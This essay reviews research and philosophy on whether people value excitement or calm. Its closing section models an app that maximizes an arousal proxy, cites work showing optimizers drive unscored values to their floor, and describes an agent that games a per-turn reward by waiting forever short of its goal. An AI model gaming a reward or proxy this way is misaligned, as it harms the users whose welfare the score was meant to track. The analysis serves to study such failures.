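Smiles were equally common in the two sets of books. The Taiwanese books had about four times as many calm faces, but the difference in excited faces was not significant. Tsai later summarised this research, together with a study of magazines, as showing more excited and fewer calm smiles in North America, but the storybooks clearly support only the finding about calm smiles. A face counted as calm only if its eyes were closed, so some of the "calm" characters may have been asleep.

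Only three of the 20 Taiwanese bestsellers had Taiwanese authors, and the differences held when the researchers compared only books by Western authors. Taiwanese parents, or the publishers and shops that served them, were apparently choosing calmer books by Western authors. This suggests that the books reflect what adults already value, but it does not show that they teach children to value it.

To test that, the researchers randomly assigned 77 children to hear one of two stories about a child's perfect day. In the exciting version, the character does a cannonball into the pool, runs, swings high and bangs on drums. In the calm one, the character floats, walks slowly, swings low and taps the drums softly. The children then chose activities for their own perfect playground. Those who heard the exciting story chose more exciting activities (d = 0.66), including ones that were not in the story.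 They were also more likely to think the excited smile was happier. But the story did not change which smile they would rather be.

The result for the happier smile is weak evidence because, after each of the five scenes, the adult reading the story asked the child to look at the character's smile and "see how happy he is". The playground result is more convincing because it extended to new activities. The effect is also surprisingly large for one short story, about the size of the difference between European American and Taiwanese children in the same experiment (d = 0.69). Either children's ideals are very easy to change, or the playground task measures a passing mood as well as an ideal. The researchers did not ask the children again later, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

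*Emotion displays in media* extends the comparison to Romanian, Turkish and Euro-American storybooks. It does not include Taiwanese books, so it cannot confirm the original contrast. Its introduction describes Taiwanese people as preferring quiet emotions "like contentment", but the 2007 researchers studied calm smiles and activities, not contentment.

### Religious texts and meditation classes

Tsai, Felicity Miao and Emma Seppala looked for the same kind of teaching in religion. In *Good Feelings in Christianity and Buddhism* (2007), they predicted that Christianity values excitement more, and calm less, than Buddhism does. They compared the ideals of Christian and Buddhist practitioners, then the feelings encouraged in each religion's classical texts and popular self-help books. Tsai reports in *Dynamics of ideal affect* that the Christian self-help books encouraged excitement more and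 calm less than the Buddhist ones, and that the Gospels differed in the same way from the Dhammapada, a collection of verses of Buddhist teaching.

The Gospels and the Dhammapada differ in genre as well as religion. The Gospels tell the story of a life, so they have more occasion to describe excited crowds than the Dhammapada, which mostly gives advice. Comparing practitioners has a different problem, because someone who already wants calm may be drawn to Buddhism, or to the parts of it that offer calm.

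Koopmann-Holm, Sze and colleagues (2013), in *Buddhist-Inspired Meditation Increases the Value of Calm*, dealt with this problem by assigning students to meditate or not. They first compared 43 students who had meditated for at least a year with 48 who did not meditate. The meditators wanted to feel calmer and less excited than the non-meditators did, but did not report feeling any calmer. They then randomly assigned 96 female students to a mindfulness class, a compassion meditation class, an improvisational theatre class or no class. The classes met for two hours a week for eight weeks, and 74 of the women finished the study.

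At the end, the women in the two meditation groups wanted calm more than the others did. The theatre class did not have this effect, although it also gave people a teacher, a group and homework. The women in the meditation groups did not feel significantly calmer or more satisfied with life than the other women. They also did not want excitement any less, so the difference in how much experienced meditators wanted excitement may have come from who chooses to meditate.

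The meditators may have given the answers they thought a meditation class should produce. To check, the researchers asked 102 other students to imagine taking each class. These students expected meditation to make them feel calmer as well as want calm more. The researchers argue that if expectations had shaped the women's answers, felt calm should have risen too. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because after eight weeks of hearing that calm is valuable, a woman might find it easier to say she wants more calm than to claim calm she has not felt.

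### Leading and following

Books and classes may pass on an ideal, but that doesn't explain why a culture would prefer one feeling to another. Tsai proposed that people want excitement when they aim to influence others and calm when they aim to adjust to them, and *Influence and Adjustment Goals* (Tsai, Miao and colleagues, 2007) tested this explanation.

In a survey of 568 students, European Americans cared more about influencing others than Hong Kong Chinese did (d = 1.08), and less about adjusting (d = 0.66). Differences in influence goals statistically accounted for the gap in how much the two groups wanted excitement, but differences in adjustment goals accounted for only part of the gap in how much they wanted calm. The correlations were weak, at 0.23 between influence goals and wanting excitement and 0.15 between adjustment goals and wanting calm, so each type of goal explained no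 more than about 5 per cent of the variation. A survey also cannot show whether the goals shape the ideals or the reverse, since people who like excitement may also like to be in charge.

Three experiments assigned the goals at random. In the first, 45 pairs of women sat on opposite sides of a small screen with identical sets of cards showing abstract shapes. One woman, the leader, put 12 cards in any order she liked and described each one until her partner, the matcher, could put hers in the same order. After eight cards, the experimenter stopped them and asked how they felt and how they would ideally like to feel right then. Leaders wanted excitement more than matchers did (d = 0.45). Matchers wanted calm more than leaders did, but this difference was not significant.

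The word "leader" might suggest energy by itself, so the second experiment called the roles A and B. All 94 women first arranged the cards as they liked, and those assigned to adjust then had to take their own arrangement apart. This time both differences were significant (d = 0.45 for excitement and 0.39 for calm). The role did not significantly change how excited or calm the women actually felt in either experiment.

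In the third experiment, 140 men and women prepared either to give instructions for a building task or to follow them. They were told their partner was late, but there was no partner. While they waited, they chose between two music discs, one with a surfer on the cover and one with a man meditating above a bay. The odds of choosing the surfer were 3.6 times as high among those preparing to give instructions. This measure does not rely on ratings, but the researchers had asked people to pick the disc that would help them most in their role, and someone may think lively music useful for giving instructions without wanting a livelier life.

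The roles had similar effects on European American, Asian American and Hong Kong Chinese students, which suggests that the link between goals and ideals is not specific to one culture. But the evidence from the card tasks is weak. All three significant differences in wanting excitement or calm had p values between about 0.03 and 0.05, which is common when samples are barely large enough to detect an effect, and the true effects may well be smaller than reported.

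The theory also has to explain why the 2025 meta-analysis did not find a gap in calm. Briefly following someone else's instructions may make a person want to be calm and still tell us little about what a whole culture wants. In the 2007 survey, European Americans already wanted calm more than excitement (0.91 against 0.68 on ipsatized scores). The researchers noted that this was contrary to their earlier work and left it for others to replicate. The much larger data set later showed the same preference.

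Tsai also suggests that the United States values excitement because its founders were immigrants who took large risks for a better life, and that Chinese culture values calm because of its Confucian, Taoist and Buddhist traditions. These historical explanations are plausible, but they can't be tested by experiment, and many other histories could explain the same facts.

### Enjoying what one values

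The theory's third premise is that ideals affect what people do. They might also affect how much people enjoy it. The woman in the garden may enjoy her quiet afternoon partly because she thinks calm is a good way to feel.

Chim, Hogan and colleagues (2017) tested this in four studies, reported in *Valuing Calm Enhances Enjoyment of Calming (vs. Exciting) Amusement Park Rides*. In the first, the more people valued calm, the more they remembered enjoying calming episodes in their lives relative to exciting ones. In the second and third, the more people valued calm, the more they enjoyed calming amusement park rides relative to exciting ones, in both the United States and Hong Kong. These three studies cannot show that valuing calm caused the enjoyment, since someone who dislikes roller coasters may come to value calm for that reason.

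In the fourth study, an experiment, researchers randomly assigned people either to a condition that encouraged them to value calm or to a control condition, then had them do gentle or intense exercise. People encouraged to value calm who then exercised gently reported greater enjoyment, as the theory predicts. This is the most direct evidence that an ideal can change how pleasant an activity is.

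Excitement did not work in the same way. In a doctoral dissertation, *The key to happiness depends on how you ideally want to feel*, Chim (2013) found that people who valued excitement more expected to enjoy an exciting ride more. But valuing excitement was not significantly related to how much they enjoyed exciting activities at the time or remembered enjoying them. Chim suggests that valuing calm may therefore be an easier path to happiness. That conclusion may be too strong, because most people who agree to go on an exciting ride probably enjoy it, which leaves little variation for an ideal to explain. Still, the ideal's link to anticipation but not to enjoyment resembles the split between wanting and liking.

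Tsai and her colleagues studied amusement park rides in Hong Kong and found that people's ideals were more closely related to the feelings they expected and remembered than to the feelings they reported during the ride. If this is generally true, a questionnaire about the past week partly reflects what people value, as well as what they felt. For example, someone who values calm might remember time in the garden as better than it was.

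### Choosing doctors, job applicants and borrowers

Tsai links ideals to many everyday choices. People who value excitement more tend to prefer exciting music, physically demanding activities and drinks with exciting rather than calm packaging or themes. She and her colleagues also suggest that Americans take up extreme sports and abuse stimulants more than Chinese people do because they value excitement more. This explanation is much more speculative, since prices, laws and access to skate parks and drugs also differ between the two countries.

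Ideals may also affect whom people trust. The more people value excitement, the more positively they rate physicians who promote an energetic lifestyle over a relaxed one. When choosing between an excitement-focused and a calm-focused physician, people tend to pick the one who matches how they want to feel. If one doctor recommends a brisk run and another a slow walk, a patient may trust only one of them, even if the advice is equally good. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that changing a patient's ideal would change the patient's choice.

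Tsai (2017) reviews evidence that affective ideals shape how people judge and respond to others. In research on job applications, European Americans were more likely than Hong Kong Chinese to favour an excited applicant over a calm one. If employers take excitement as a sign of ability, a capable but calm applicant loses out for reasons unrelated to the job. In some jobs, though, such as leading children's holiday activities, visible enthusiasm may be part of the work.

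Researchers found a similar pattern on a website for lending money to people around the world, where lenders tended to favour borrowers whose smiles matched the kind of positive feeling valued in the lenders' own culture. This is useful evidence because the lenders were using real money. But the researchers did not decide who smiled in which photograph, and borrowers with broad smiles may differ from others in their photographs, their stories or the loans they want. Park and colleagues' brain scans suggest one possible mechanism for the preference, since women whose brains responded relatively more to excited faces later chose those faces more often.

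### What happiness means at different ages

People's idea of happiness may also change as they grow older. In *The Shifting Meaning of Happiness* (2011), Cassie Mogilner, Sepandar Kamvar and Jennifer Aaker analysed feelings described in 12 million personal blogs and ran surveys and laboratory experiments. Younger people tended to associate happiness with excitement, and older people with peacefulness. The researchers think this happens because people focus more on the present and less on the future as they age.

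The 2025 meta-analysis supports only half of this. Older people did want excitement less than younger ones, but they did not want calm more.

The two results are compatible if the wish for calm grows only relative to the wish for excitement. Suppose a woman rates her wish for excitement at 3.6 and for calm at 4.0 when she is 25, and at 3.4 and 4.0 when she is 65. She wants calm as much as before, but the gap between the two ratings has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. If asked whether happiness is more like excitement or peacefulness, she would be more likely to choose peacefulness at 65. The two studies also asked about different things, because what a person associates with the word "happy" may not be what she wants to feel.

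Neither result shows how individuals change, since both compare people of different ages. The meta-analysis also included few older people, so it may have missed people wanting more calm late in life. A measure that gives higher scores for excitement would still tend to suit younger people better, whether the age groups differ because of age or generation.

### How strong the causal evidence is

Six of the studies described here randomly assigned people to conditions to test cause and effect: the storybook experiment, the two card tasks, the choice of music, the meditation classes and the exercise study. The first five tested whether something could change what people want to feel, or the choices used as a sign of it. Only the exercise study tested whether changing an ideal changes how people experience an activity. The text comparisons, physician ratings and lending data fit the theory but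 cannot establish causes by themselves.

Tsai is an author of all six experiments. The second card task repeated the main result of the first, and the music experiment extended it to men, but the same team ran all three. This doesn't suggest that the results are wrong, but one laboratory's particular choices, such as how it selects participants or words its questions, could affect all of them. In the meta-analysis, the gap in ideal calm was larger in other teams' data than in hers.

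It is also unknown how long the changes last. The children chose their playgrounds just after the story, the card players answered in the middle of the task, and the meditators gave their final answers after the eighth class. A team with no stake in the theory could repeat the storybook experiment with a new story and question the children again a month later, which would be more informative than another survey.

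The evidence that people's stated ideals can shift is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that one lesson changes them permanently is weak.

### When the target moves

Some researchers measure well-being by how far people's feelings fall short of their ideals. This measure compares each person with her own ideal, so her score can change when only the ideal does. Suppose the woman from the Saturday example wants calm at 4 on a five-point scale and feels it at 3, a shortfall of 1. After a meditation class, she wants calm at 4.5 and still feels it at 3. Her shortfall has grown to 1.5, so she counts as worse off, although she feels just as calm as before. In the meditation experiment, the gap between wanted and felt calm did grow more than in the control groups, but life satisfaction did not fall.

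The shortfall can also shrink without her feeling any calmer. If advertisements or an app she uses every day persuaded her that calm is dull, her ideal might drop from 4 to 3 and the shortfall would disappear. An organisation paid to reduce shortfalls could find it easier to lower her ideal than to help her feel calmer.

Even without any such influence, one answer may not represent a person well. Tsai reports two studies in which people rated their feelings and ideals repeatedly in daily life. Ideals varied less than feelings, but Chinese Americans' ideals varied more from moment to moment than European Americans' did. A target taken from a single questionnaire would therefore fit some groups better than others.

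One remedy is to record people's ideals before a programme starts and judge the programme by those. This prevents the programme from improving its score by changing people's ideals, but it also ignores changes that people are glad of, such as learning to enjoy a quiet garden. Recording both ideals and feelings before and after the programme would at least show whether a better score came from a change in how people felt or in what they wanted.

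## Whether an exciting life is a happier one

If people's ideals depend partly on what others have taught them, asking people how they want to feel cannot fully settle whether an exciting life is happier than a calm one. Someone who wants to measure happiness by arousal needs an argument that does not rest on anyone's tastes. The most natural one has three premises:

- Happiness is pleasure.
- A more intense pleasure is more happiness.
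- The intensity of a pleasure is how aroused the person is while feeling it.

If all three are true, then when two pleasant moments last equally long, the one with higher arousal is happier. Even then, the argument would not justify scoring happiness by heart rate alone, because it applies only to pleasant feelings.

### Strong pleasure and high arousal

Some psychologists have equated arousal with the intensity of feeling. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2013) quotes one group as writing in 1987 that arousal "reflects little more than intensity". If that were true, a graph of felt arousal against valence would form a V, with arousal lowest when people felt neither good nor bad and rising as they felt better or worse. Some feelings would then be impossible: very pleasant ones with low arousal, such as serenity; very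 unpleasant ones with low arousal, such as depression; and neutral ones with high arousal, such as some kinds of surprise.

Kuppens and colleagues tested the V against several alternatives in eight data sets, all from students, including models in which valence and arousal are unrelated or pleasure peaks at medium arousal. Some students rated their reactions to pictures or paintings, and others rated how they felt at that moment or during a recent emotion. In the two daily-life studies, students recorded their feelings when a device beeped at random times. The table shows how much of the variation in one kind of rating the best statistical model explained using the other.

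| What students rated | Arousal explained by valence | Valence explained by arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 956 pictures (average ratings) | 34% | 10% |
| Sets of 60 pictures (individual ratings) | 18% | 3% |
| 16 pictures balanced for valence and arousal | 9% | 1% |
| 9 modern paintings | 3% | 0% |
| A remembered emotion | 8% | 1% |
| Feelings at that moment | 6% | 2% |
| Daily life, 80 students | 1% | 0% |
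| Daily life, 349 students | 1% | 1% |

In seven of the eight data sets, arousal followed a V, usually a lopsided one, but the relation was weak outside the large picture sets. Much of the V may come from the choice of pictures, because the usual collection contains few that are both pleasant and calm. When the researchers used 16 pictures spread evenly over the possible combinations of pleasantness and arousal, the V disappeared and only a slight upward line remained.

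The last column matters most for a happiness proxy, which has to infer pleasure from arousal. In daily life, how activated students felt explained at most 1 per cent of the variation in how pleasant they felt.

A defender could reply that these figures mix pleasant and unpleasant feelings, while the argument concerns only pleasant ones. This reply has some support, since arousal rose more steeply with pleasure than with displeasure in five of the eight data sets. But among the 80 students who kept a diary for a week, the published estimates put felt arousal only about 0.7 points higher on a nine-point scale at the most pleasant answer than at neutral. Those students each gave a single mark on a grid, and noise in such ratings probably weakens the relation somewhat, but the other daily-life study used many words and found much the same.

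People also differ widely around these averages. In all five data sets with repeated ratings, some people felt more activated as they felt better, and others felt quieter. For the second group, a higher arousal score would tend to mean less pleasure. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2017), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience Varies With Personality and Culture*, looked for the sources of these differences. Early results in the 2013 article suggested that extraverts were more likely than others to feel active when they felt good, and that the V was steepest in Canada and Spain, shallower in Japan and South Korea, and almost flat in Hong Kong.

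A much larger survey complicates the cultural pattern. *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* reports how 8,590 people in 33 societies felt at a moment they remembered. Across the sample, arousal rose with pleasant feelings but not with unpleasant ones. Valence explained 5 per cent of the variation in arousal in Finland and 43 per cent in Beijing, so a strong link is not peculiar to the West. The Beijing figure is the best evidence for the intensity argument, but it leaves more than half the variation unexplained. Memory may also exaggerate the link, because people may recall a goal or a quarrel more readily than an uneventful afternoon.

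The defender could avoid all this evidence by defining an intense pleasure as an activated one. But then the premise that a more intense pleasure is more happiness would mean that a more activated pleasure is more happiness, which the argument was supposed to prove. If "intense" instead means how good a pleasure feels, the premise is plausible, but arousal is a poor guide to intensity.

### An hour of contentment and a minute of elation

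Even if someone could measure how good each moment feels, intensity would not be enough, because pleasures also last for different lengths of time. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists intensity and duration as separate parts of a pleasure's value, along with how certain and how near the pleasure is. To judge an action, Bentham also counted the chance that more pleasure will follow ("fecundity"), the chance that pain will not follow ("purity"), and the number of people affected.

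Bentham told his readers to add up the pleasures and subtract the pains, but did not give a formula for combining intensity with duration. The simplest is to multiply them:

amount of pleasure = average intensity × minutes

If mild contentment has an intensity of 2 and elation an intensity of 10, an hour of contentment totals 120 (2 × 60 minutes) and a minute of elation totals 10. Elation would have to be 60 times as intense as contentment for the minute to match the hour.

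The same method can favour excitement. Suppose the woman's two hours in the garden have a constant intensity of 3, for a total of 360. At the match, she has 90 minutes of ordinary enjoyment, also at 3, 20 minutes of dread at −4 and 10 minutes of elation at 9. The match then totals 270 − 80 + 90 = 280, which is less than the garden. If she enjoys the ordinary minutes at 5 instead, the match totals 460, which is more than the garden. Her ordinary enjoyment of the game affects the result more than her elation at the goal.

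An arousal score would instead fall the longer she was content in the garden. In the invented readings used earlier, excitement averaged 1.35 above rest and contentment 0.25 below it. If the readings are added up minute by minute, a minute of excitement scores 1.35, an hour of contentment scores −15 and two hours score −30. Replacing negative values with zero would stop the fall, but the afternoon would still score zero however long it lasted.

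Bentham's sum works only on a scale where 10 means five times as much pleasure as 2, which an ordinary rating from 0 to 10 does not guarantee. If elation is 100 times as intense as mild contentment, a minute of elation contains more pleasure than an hour of mild contentment. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), thought the only way to decide which of two pleasures is more intense was to ask people who have felt both. They could say how many minutes of contentment they would give up for a minute of elation, but they may well give different answers, and the same person may change her mind once the elation has passed.

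Elation is also hard to prolong. Mill wrote that exalted pleasure lasts only moments or, in some cases, hours or days with interruptions. He thought happiness was impossible if it meant continuous excitement. A measure that counts only exciting moments therefore leaves out most of the hours in even a very exciting life.

### Settled pleasure

The Greek philosopher Epicurus also believed that pleasure is the goal of life, but he ranked quiet pleasure highest. His ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (English edition of 1925), quotes him as dividing pleasures into those of motion (joy and delight) and those of rest (peace of mind and freedom from pain). The rival Cyrenaic school counted only pleasures of motion, so an arousal measure is closer to their view.

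Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain has gone. He distinguished the pleasure in motion of drinking when thirsty from the settled pleasure of no longer being thirsty. Once the thirst has gone, a finer drink can vary the pleasure but cannot increase it. If Epicurus is right, the woman in the garden cannot become happier by going to the match, as long as nothing is troubling her.

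In *De Finibus*, the Roman statesman Cicero presents the Epicurean case through a character called Torquatus and then attacks it in his own voice. His main objection, in Book II, is that being without pain is not the same as feeling pleasure. He distinguishes pleasure, pain, and the lack of either, which he says is his own condition as he speaks. He asks whether a man who isn't thirsty and mixes a drink for someone else feels the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus complains of quibbling instead of answering. Cicero was writing as an opponent, so a real Epicurean might have given a better answer, perhaps that the two men feel different kinds of pleasure.

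Cicero's objection succeeds against the Epicurean definition of pleasure as freedom from pain, since a person under anaesthetic is free from pain and trouble but enjoys nothing. It is a much weaker objection to contentment, which is not Cicero's middle condition between pleasure and pain. The American workers who rated emotions found contentment clearly pleasant. They found happiness more pleasant still, which counts against the Epicurean claim that nothing can be more pleasant than being free from pain. Watson and Tellegen made the opposite mistake to the Epicureans when they treated calm, which is a pleasure, as close to an absence of feeling.

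Scholars also disagree about what Epicurus meant by the two kinds of pleasure. *Epicurus' "Kinetic" and "Katastematic" Pleasures* argues that the distinction depends on whether a pleasure removes pain, not on whether it involves motion or stillness. On that reading, the pleasure of drinking when thirsty is a settled one, even though drinking involves motion. Epicurus would then give less direct support to the view that calm is better than excitement, though he still named peace of mind as a pleasure in its own right.

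### Happiness as an emotional condition

The philosopher Daniel Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, also rejects the premise that happiness is pleasure. He argues that many pleasures are not plausibly part of a person's happiness. A woman may enjoy a biscuit, for example, without being any happier. He adds that a credible account of happiness must include moods, satisfaction with life, or both, and that neither reduces to pleasure.

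Haybron identifies happiness with a person's emotional condition as a whole. *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the book's three groups of states: attunement, which includes tranquillity; engagement, which includes vitality and absorption in what one is doing; and endorsement, which includes joy. His account also covers people's tendency to fall into these moods, so one cheerful evening during a depression does not make someone happy.

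The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Happiness* (2011) describes a deeply distressed woman who keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, and who breaks down in tears only in the odd quiet moment. A simple balance of pleasant and unpleasant experience might count her as happy, but Haybron's account would not. An arousal measure could do even worse by giving her a high score because she is so busy. Someone who equates happiness with pleasure might answer that her distress must make the busy hours less pleasant too, so a careful sum would include it. Whether that is right depends on how much of an emotion a person can have without feeling it.

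In Haybron's account, calm is only part of happiness, but his list of states does not determine how much tranquillity should count relative to vitality, so two people who accept the account could still disagree about whether a serene monk is happier than a lively football fan.

Mill also included both, writing that "the main constituents of a satisfied life appear to be two," tranquillity and excitement. He thought either is often enough alone, because people with much tranquillity can be content with little pleasure, and people with much excitement can put up with a good deal of pain. He added that the two support each other, since a long spell of either creates a wish for the other. Mill gave no data for this observation, but if he was right, a calm afternoon helps make the evening's match enjoyable, and a measure that scored each hour separately would miss this.

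### Contentment with too little

Treating calm as the standard has its own faults. The best known is that people can be content because they have lowered their expectations. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster used the term adaptive preference formation for the way people stop wanting what they cannot have, without choosing to. The Indian economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. People who have been poor or dominated for years may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their reported happiness can hide how badly they are treated.

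Contentment is especially open to this objection, because a person can come to feel that she has enough either by getting more or by expecting less. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about satisfaction with life. People in one country might report being very satisfied because they would accept anything short of agony, while people elsewhere had more of what they cared about but were less satisfied because they expected more still. If the first country's government aimed at contentment, it would then have little reason to improve the schools.

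One reply is that the objection applies to other happiness measures too. A poor woman with no prospects may be thrilled by a lottery draw, so a measure of excitement would not reveal her poverty. This is a good reply to people who prefer to measure excitement, but it does not show that contentment is a good guide to how well someone's life is going.

A better reply is that wanting less can be wise. Epicurus advised people to be content with little if they do not have much, because those who need luxury least enjoy it most. Mill thought the foundation of happiness was not expecting more from life than it can give. Elster himself distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberate attempts to shape one's own desires. So it matters how a person came to want less. The contentment of the woman in the garden looks sound if she turned down a promotion because she preferred her weekends, but much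 less so if she stopped wanting it after her employer had refused her for years. Her feelings, pulse and questionnaire answers could be the same in both cases, so measuring her present state could not show which had happened.

It might help to ask whether she would still be content if the promotion became available, but people who have never had a choice may find this hard to imagine. Elster's distinction also has unclear cases, since most people change their desires partly by choice and partly because they have to.

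Some defenders of calm would accept all this and say that the refused woman really is content, and that the wrong done to her is a separate matter. This reply works if "happiness" means a state of mind, but not if it means a life that goes well, which is how many philosophers have used the word. Even if happiness is a state of mind, an accurate contentment score can still be a bad target for a government.

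### Calm and achievement

A calm life may also be empty. Philosophers who think that some things, such as knowledge or using one's abilities, are good for people regardless of how they feel about them often raise this objection. The encyclopedia's example is a contented couch potato, who enjoys his life and gets what he wants but does not live well by this standard.

Mill reached a similar verdict while holding that pleasure is what matters. He distinguished happiness from contentment, and argued that a creature with few capacities is easiest to satisfy fully. He wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because Socrates knows both sides of the comparison, while the fool knows only his own. It is doubtful that Socrates knows both. He may once have been idle and foolish, but remembering that is different from knowing what it is like to be a contented fool who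 wants nothing else.

These objections show that contentment is not all that matters, but they give no reason to prefer excitement. A surgeon may be calm during the best work of her life, and a gambler can have thrilling evenings for thirty years and achieve nothing. Another worry is that contented people may stop trying. The workers who rated emotions said that contentment involves a weaker desire to acquire things than happiness does. But wanting more possessions is different from wanting to write a good book, and the ratings do not show whether content people achieve less.

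Under Mill's test, people who know both a calm and an exciting life well would say which they prefer, and the majority would decide if they disagreed. The surveys in which people said they wanted calm somewhat more than excitement did not check whether anyone had lived both ways, so they do not meet this test. If a survey did check and 60 of 100 experienced judges preferred the calm life, Mill's rule would rank it higher, but the other 40 would also know both lives and might be right about which one makes them happier.

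## What happens when an optimizer maximizes an arousal score

Most people want both excitement and calm, regardless of whether an excited or a calm life is happier. An arousal score gives an optimizer no incentive to preserve any calm. The harm depends on how much each person values calm, how far the optimizer can raise their arousal, and whether anyone can stop it or change the score.

### Ten free hours

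Suppose an app plans ten free hours for the woman from the Saturday example. It gives her h hours of exciting activities and c hours of calm ones, so h + c = 10. How good the day is for her is given by:

welfare = a√h + b√c

The weights a and b measure how much she values excitement and calm. Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either kind adds less to her welfare than the one before. If a is 1, the first exciting hour adds 1, the second adds 0.41 and the tenth adds 0.16.

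Her day is best when moving a few minutes from one kind of activity to the other would make no difference, which happens when h = 10a² ÷ (a² + b²). If she values both equally (a = b = 1), she should have five hours of each, for a welfare of 4.47. An app whose score counts only exciting hours would plan ten exciting hours and no calm ones, for a welfare of 3.16. The table also shows the results if she values one kind twice as much as the other.

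| Her weights | Best split (exciting, calm) | Best welfare | If the score counts only excitement | If the score counts only calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (a = 1, b = 1) | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 (29% lower) | 3.16 (29% lower) |
| Prefers calm (a = 1, b = 2) | 2 and 8 | 7.07 | 3.16 (55% lower) | 6.32 (11% lower) |
| Prefers excitement (a = 2, b = 1) | 8 and 2 | 7.07 | 6.32 (11% lower) | 3.16 (55% lower) |

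Maximizing a score that counts only calm does as much harm as maximizing one that counts only excitement, but it harms different people. An app that tried to minimize a smartwatch's stress score would make roughly the mistake of counting only calm. The percentages come from an invented formula, so they illustrate the pattern and do not estimate real losses.

The harm may not show at first. Suppose the woman starts with one exciting hour and nine calm ones, and the app adds exciting hours one at a time.

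| Exciting hours (the app's score) | Welfare, equal weights | Welfare, prefers calm | Welfare, prefers excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 7.07 | 5.66 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 4.24 | 5.66 | 7.07 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 6.32 |

With equal weights, her welfare rises until she has five exciting hours, then falls. At nine exciting hours it is back at its starting level, and losing the last calm hour lowers it more than losing the previous four did. A company that tested the app by moving people from one exciting hour to three would find that welfare rose with the score, though only slightly among those who prefer calm. It could reasonably conclude that the score was a good proxy for welfare, but this would be wrong for every increase past the best split.

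The model also understates the problem with the arousal score, because it assumes that the app can recognize pleasant excitement. In the invented readings used earlier, fear scored higher than excitement, so an app that maximized bodily arousal itself would plan ten frightening hours.

### When a score leaves out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a person values several things, and an optimizer receives a score that counts only some of them. Increasing any of these things uses limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The optimizer keeps improving the score for as long as it can.

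The first result is that if this process settles, everything the score leaves out ends at its floor. If some calm remained above the floor, the optimizer could raise the score by removing a little of it and using the freed time for something that counts, so the process would not have finished. This is why the woman ends up with no calm hours, whatever her weights.

A thing at its floor is not always a disaster, as the woman who prefers excitement shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger theorem says when the loss can be as large as one likes, and it has two conditions:

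- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of welfare, the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set.)
- At least one thing the score omits has a low enough floor.

If both conditions hold, the optimizer eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, however low. This happens however the optimizer works and whichever incomplete score it has. The first condition holds, for example, when each thing brings less and less benefit relative to its cost, the benefits and costs of different things simply add up, and no cost shrinks towards zero.

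The ten-hour model has diminishing returns, but losing all calm does only limited harm in it, because the woman keeps the full value of her excitement. If her welfare were instead ln h + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm, her best day would still be five hours of each, with a welfare of 3.22. But with only six minutes of calm her welfare would be about zero, and it would fall without limit as calm approached zero. Few people live with almost no calm, so data from ordinary days would be little help in judging which curve is closer to the truth. If the app can also plan her nights, sleep is a reason to worry that the steeper curve is.

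Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender, a program that chooses what to show people online. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community, but the score counts only the first two. Total welfare is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. Welfare again rises, levels off and falls. The mathematics is the same as for the ten hours, since writing x for √h and y for √c turns the time limit into x² + y² = 10 and welfare with equal weights into x + y. If variety and well-being cannot fall below zero, the best possible total is 20 and the optimizer ends at 14.1, 29 per cent lower.

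The result assumes that calm and excitement compete for time or something else, since otherwise maximizing one would not reduce the other. It also assumes that the optimizer never stops, but many real ones stop early because the people running them run out of money, data or patience.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a score can mislead even if it includes the real goal, when it also rewards a step on the way there. It describes an agent that earns a large reward on reaching its goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the goal is worth 100 and each attempt takes 100 turns, the agent averages 1 per turn. If the score also gives 5 per turn for waiting one step short of the goal, the agent does better by waiting there forever. The example is extreme because it needs a rare goal and a step where the agent can stay indefinitely.

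Anticipation may be such a step, since it often leads to something more pleasant, like the contented hour after a good meal. An app that gave even a little credit for anticipation could score highest by keeping the woman waiting for the penalty kick, so she never got to enjoy the result.

### The emotional tone of AI systems

None of the studies discussed here examined a system built to maximize arousal. They do show which feelings AI systems favour when companies train them for other purposes, such as pleasing users or holding their attention.

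Image generators give the clearest example of a tilt towards excitement. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and a generator from the Chinese company Baidu to imagine being human and draw themselves succeeding at an important goal. DALL-E 3 produced 113 images of excited, pleasant feelings and 2 of calm ones, while Baidu's generator produced 79 and 41. Two other AI models sorted the images, so the counts depend on how well those models recognize calm. The paper also reports a larger test statistic for the difference in excited images than these counts would give if each generator drew 200 pictures, as the design implies.

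The difference between the generators resembles the older contrast between American and East Asian ideals, but the 2025 meta-analysis doesn't support that contrast for calm. People are also naturally excited by success, and no one has done the same count of calm and excited drawings made by people. Still, DALL-E 3 almost never showed calm, which seems too extreme to reflect what people want, since all three cultural groups in the meta-analysis rated calm above excitement.

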